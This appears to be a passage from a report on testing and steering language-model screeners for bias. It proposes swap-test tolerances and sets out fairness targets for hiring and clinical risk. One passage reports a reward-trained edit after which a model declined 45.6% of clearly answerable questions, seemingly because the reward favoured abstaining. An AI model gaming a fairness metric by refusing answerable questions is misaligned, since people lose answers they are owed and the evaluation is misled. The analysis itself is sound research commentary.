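A tolerance should apply to each prompt the employer uses separately. Karvonen and Marks averaged their main results over four anti-bias instructions. Before the edit, the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction, which was larger than any of the averages.

The test also needs enough pairs. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, one model's answer changed with the name in 7.4% of pairs. At that rate, an employer needs about 2,800 pairs to measure the average gap to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be more than 5 percentage points.

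The test set should include pairs that ought to get different answers, because a model that never changes its answer will pass every swap test. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), researchers removed required qualifications from applications for 14 jobs. When Nemotron-3-Ultra answered yes or no, removing one or two qualifications didn't lower its shortlisting rate for any job, and removing three lowered it for only two jobs. When it gave a numerical score instead, removing a single qualification lowered the average score for 11 of the 14 jobs. A zero swap gap in this model's yes-or-no answers would therefore be weak evidence of fairness.

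Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should preserve: general ability, such as fluency; control over behavior closely related to the target; and that same control when the inputs change. For a screener, this could mean checking its general knowledge, its treatment of other protected traits, and its treatment of those traits in a new job posting.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) shows why the check on other traits matters. In tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, the researchers added each of 29 features at various strengths. The features were directions that an automated method had found in the model's activations. At strengths above about 5 or below about -5, the model's general knowledge deteriorated sharply.

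Within that range, turning up a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The label described the text in which the feature was active, which was a poor guide to its effect. Turning up a neutrality feature lowered bias scores in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark but also slightly reduced accuracy. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example of steering too strongly, in which the model was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse and began to discuss men in elementary teaching.

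Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects in ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They applied four methods, each aimed at stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, for a total of 160 interventions. Their main measure multiplies a coherence score by a fairness factor:

score = coherence × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

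SS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so the ideal is 50. Interventions significantly improved the score for the targeted trait in only 20.6% of cases, and they significantly worsened the scores for other traits in 31.5% of the tests on them. For example, interventions against racial stereotypes lowered the score for professions by an average of 3.2 points and the score for race by 1.7.

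A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping. A model with a coherence of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If an edit brings SS to a perfect 50 but reduces coherence to 70, the score falls to 70. Two of the four methods also set the component to zero, which is known to damage some models. The benchmark has only 78 items on religion, and none involve a decision about a person. So the results justify testing other traits, but we can't use them to estimate well how often an edit to a modern screener would harm those traits.

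Other research suggests that a single summary score can hide side effects. Raedler, Li and colleagues report in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* that steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate metrics masked this difference.

A model may also reach a fairness target by declining to answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an edit to equalize outcomes directly. The reward was −1 when the model's answer matched whichever side, stereotyped or anti-stereotyped, was more common for that occupation, and +1 otherwise. In a test of working out which person a pronoun referred to, the edit at full strength reduced Qwen2.5-3B's average gap per occupation from 60.4 to 5.9 points. But the model answered "don't know" to 45.6% of the questions that had a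 clear answer, up from 13.6%.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret this as greater caution. The reward may have encouraged it, since a "don't know" answer matches neither side. The effect was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter version, where the rate rose from 10.9% to 17.9%. An employer whose screener can refer an application to a human should count these referrals for each group, because differences in referrals could replace the differences the edit removed.

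### Two complete targets

The fairness target for a clinical risk score should be quite different from one for a résumé screener. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital has a language model estimate patients' risk of a disease from their notes, and offers a screening test to anyone whose estimated risk is at least 3.5%. Among patients with no recorded family history, 2% of group A and 4% of group B have the disease, because group B's family histories are less complete. If the two groups are the same size, an estimate that ignores group is 3% for all these patients. The hospital would then offer none of them the test, although group B's true risk is above the threshold.

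| Entry | Résumé screening | Clinical risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and legal duty | Whether to interview applicants for one job. The employer must not treat people differently by race or sex, and must be able to justify using work history. | Whether to offer a screening test. The hospital must estimate risk accurately and confirm that the law lets it use a patient's recorded group. |
| Quantity to equalize | The score of the same résumé under different names | The meaning of an estimate: among patients given 4%, about 4% in each group have the disease |
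| Contrast set | Résumés for this job, each under several A names and several B names | Pairs of notes with the same recorded group and clinical facts but different names |
| Value | The midpoint, unless performance data support another value | The average over the hospital's patients, after which the hospital refits the estimates to outcomes in each group |
| Tolerance and test population | An average gap below 1 point for each prompt in use, on 3,000 pairs from recent applicants. Swaps between groups change no more answers than swaps within a group. Scores fall when a required qualification is missing. | Estimates near the threshold within 1 point of the true rate, on about 1,500 patients per group. A new name alone changes almost nothing. A change in the recorded group still changes the estimate where the evidence supports it. |
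| Notions left unmet | Equal interview rates (55% and 35%), balanced error rates and counterfactual fairness | Blindness to group, equal testing rates and balanced error rates |

Under both targets, a name by itself should change nothing, but the targets differ on whether the model may use group membership. In the clinic, ignoring group membership would deny group B patients a test that their risk justifies. The same problem can arise in hiring when career gaps mean different things in the two groups, but under American employment law, accuracy doesn't justify scoring people by race or sex.

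Scarcity also matters, because an interview for one applicant often means one fewer for someone else, while a test for a group B patient need not take one away from a group A patient. This argument would be weaker if the hospital had only a limited number of tests. The hospital can also check its estimates more easily, because many untested patients who have the disease will eventually be diagnosed. An employer seldom learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

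In the clinical contrast set, both notes in a pair state the same group, so subtraction cancels the group's contribution and leaves a steering vector that contains only what the name adds. But the model may encode the name and the recorded group along the same direction, and then the edit would suppress both. The last test in the tolerance entry would reveal this, and the hospital could then remove names from the notes instead of editing the activations.

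The clinical target should use group membership only provisionally. Some medical calculators lost almost no accuracy when doctors dropped race from them, so the hospital should first show that including group membership improves calibration. It should stop using group membership once it has collected fuller family histories that predict risk just as well.

### Whether group rates belong in the edit

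Neither target requires the edit to equalize selection rates. A selection rate depends on both the model and the applicants, so an edit that equalizes rates in one pool can create a gap in the next. Thresholds and job requirements outside the model are easier to inspect and defend than an edit, and easier to change when the pool changes. Adjusting these instead also preserves the meaning of the model's scores, so the employer can see how many suitable people it would lose under a different rule. The increase in "don't know" answers in *DSO* is some further evidence for this approach, though that experiment balanced stereotypes and did not involve a real applicant pool.

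The main objection to leaving group rates outside the model is that nobody may deal with them. A supplier can say that selection rates are the employer's responsibility, while the employer treats the supplier's zero swap gap as proof of fairness. The tools outside the model are also limited. Separate cut-offs for each group would be disparate treatment. With a single cut-off, any value between 0.20 and 0.70 selects the same people in the pool after the swapped-name edit. A single cut-off also can't change how much weight the model gives to work history. A language model has no setting for that weight, and written instructions may not change it reliably.

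The objection is right that some job criteria are inside the model, but the employer can address them without targeting group rates. It could write a second target for work history, with a contrast set of résumés that differ only in whether they show a career gap. Moving that component halfway to its midpoint would halve the weight on work history and narrow the gap in interview rates without creating a swap gap. The employer would still need a job-related reason for the change. In both targets, it should also name the person who will count interviews by group once the screener is in use, because a swap test would never reveal an adverse-impact ratio of 0.64.
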